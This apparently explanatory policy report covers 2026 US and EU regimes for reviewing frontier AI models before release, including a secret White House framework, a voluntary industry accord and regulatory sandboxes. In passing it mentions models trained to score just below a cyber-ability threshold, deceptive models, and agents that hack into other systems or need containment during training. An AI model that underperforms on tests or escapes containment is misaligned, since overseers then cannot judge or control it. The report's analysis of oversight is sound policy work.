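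The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut it to a maximum of 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

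Under the text, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", and so before even a limited preview. If the preview lasts another month, the public may wait two months after the government first sees the model. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called for stronger, binding national rules on the day Trump signed the order. These rules would include compulsory tests of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body.

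### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, a compulsory Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an alleged way to get past their safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, which it considered the only way to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

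Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, also saw no factual basis for the order. He had read an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, and found no dangers that other public models didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government may have known something he didn't, but if it gives its evidence only verbally, outsiders can't check how serious the danger is.

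Every safeguard has some weakness. A review before release might have found this one earlier and let Anthropic repair it without cutting anyone off.

### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

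OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". This position is compatible with its call for compulsory testing. A government tests a model once, but approving customers gives it a say in each of the developer's business relationships, and the work grows with the number of customers. If each check took two hours, one official could check 20 customers in a week but would need about 20 years to check 20,000.

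The argument for the checks is that a government may know things about a customer that a developer can't find out, such as that a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service or that spies have already broken into its network. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Restricting a preview to a small group of known users also limits the damage if a safeguard fails. These are good reasons to check the first customers of a model with dangerous cyber abilities, especially if they get lighter safeguards than the public, but they don't justify checking everyone who later buys the ordinary product. OpenAI also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below its Critical threshold.

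The main weakness of the June process was its lack of rules. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the executive order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' warning that a company cannot appeal an informal decision that goes against it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

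### The unpublished framework

The June order called for a framework that was supposed to provide those rules. The White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At a 4 August meeting, officials showed companies the final text but didn't let anyone photograph or scan it.

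Most of what the public knows about the review process comes from unnamed people who were at the meetings or close to them. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that the process covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and several offices take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets reviewers examine something closer to the finished product, but leaves earlier research and internal use unexamined.

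The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on companies that want good relations with Washington, so it has little influence over Chinese developers. A review can therefore delay a closed American model while a comparable Chinese one remains free to download.

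More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that the briefings mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, and that the coalition thinks the secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories. The secrecy may also weaken the framework, because companies that don't know the terms may not volunteer, a concern people in the industry raised with Semafor. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it's unclear whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments. That matters to Britain's AISI, which relies on early access.

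Governments have reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. If they published a test of cyber abilities, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and details of secure storage could help thieves. Neither reason applies to the length of a review, the grounds for a decision or a company's right to challenge it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the US government's framework for reviewing AI models before release (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government first released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the government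 withheld another 30 records in full, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". As far as the public record shows, the framework was still secret in early December.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and board oversight. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls cover training as well as deployment and should prevent models from hacking or getting into other systems unintentionally. The accord therefore covers the stage when the summer's breaches happened, which the June order largely leaves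 out.

Nobody can enforce President Trump's AI safety accord. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares it with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later cancelled. The new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm.

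The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. The companies will therefore write the standards, pay the auditors and review the results themselves. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

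### When each set of duties begins

| Regime | During training | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission when a model will pass the computing threshold; most research is exempt | Mostly exempt | Documentation, tests, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and protection of unreleased weights | Regular risk summaries to the state | Public report on each new model |
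| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| US executive order, voluntary | The developer can ask whether a model is covered | No duty | Up to 30 days of government access before other partners get the model |
| September accord, voluntary | Internal controls, to be checked by an outside auditor | Unclear, since "deployment" may or may not include it | The same controls and audits |

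### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act requires every EU member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Suppose a start-up builds software that decides which hospital patients a doctor should see first. It agrees on a plan with the authority, develops and tests the software for a limited time, and gets advice on how the law applies. If the start-up follows the plan in good faith, the authority can't fine it for violating the Act during the trial, though the start-up must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the start-up receives a report it can use to show regulators that the software complies.

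The authority learns which rules are unclear, what evidence a small company can realistically produce, and how the product fails. It can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025, focuses more on removing rules. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change, for two years at a time, federal regulations that hinder an AI product. It would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would limit them. The office would tell Congress which rules it had waived, so that lawmakers could consider repealing them. The company would be able to sell its product sooner and spend less on legal costs, and the government would learn whether the waived rules protect people.

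Both schemes control a company's legal position and aren't designed to contain a dangerous model. A participant could satisfy the paperwork while running its model on a computer with an open internet connection. Many products in a regulatory sandbox also need contact with real customers or data, because the regulator wants to observe that contact. The schemes suit a known product with an uncertain legal status, but the main uncertainty about a frontier model is what it can do.

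### Disclosure, testing or permission

Governments have three main ways to influence a release. They can make the developer disclose the model's risks and the precautions taken, test the model themselves before it comes out, or forbid its release until an official approves it. The EU and the states rely mainly on disclosure, and the June order added voluntary testing. The US government came close to requiring permission in practice with GPT-5.6, and Amodei now wants a law that lets regulators block dangerous models.

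Disclosure needs the least government expertise, because the company runs the tests and officials read the results. But officials who can't run a test themselves may not notice what a company left out. Testing needs specialists, computers and secure buildings, and the federal centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is short of all three. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and enough to pay for about eight searches like the one OpenAI ran on Linux in October. The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks, but this is less useful for judging biological dangers or deceptive models. A permission system needs the same expertise as testing, and mistakes do more harm because a wrong answer blocks a safe model or approves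 a dangerous one.

Disclosure causes little delay if the company would have written the documents anyway. A 30-day review may add no delay if it runs alongside the company's final tests. If it starts only when the model is finished, it adds 30 days, which is 40% of the 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 90-day review in the earlier draft would have lasted longer than that interval. Requiring permission is riskier for developers because an understaffed agency can delay a decision indefinitely, unless the law sets a deadline and specifies what happens when the agency misses it.

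The strongest objection to giving officials discretion is that they might favour some companies for political reasons. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. In June, Anthropic received a compulsory order after releasing its model, while OpenAI received a request before releasing its model. The government said it had learned of a specific weakness in Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's launch was restricted too, so the difference doesn't prove favouritism. But without published criteria or written reasons, outsiders can't rule it out.

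Testing can also become political if officials control the testers. AP reports that the federal centre's director was fired within days of being hired in April, that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that officials will soften its findings. Fortune (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would place federal oversight in a civilian-led system. Independent staff, public criteria and a right of appeal would make any of the three approaches harder to abuse, though disclosure gives officials the fewest decisions to abuse.

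Whether a rule covers internal use depends on what triggers it. California's law covers internal use directly, so the state can ask about a model that never leaves the company. A test shortly before release comes too late to affect months of internal work, and a release permit has no effect if the developer never applies for one. A strict permit requirement could even encourage a company to keep its best model for itself. To prevent this, the law would have to require a test or permit before the model gets wide permissions inside the company, as Kwon and Casper's account of internal deployment suggests.

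ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.
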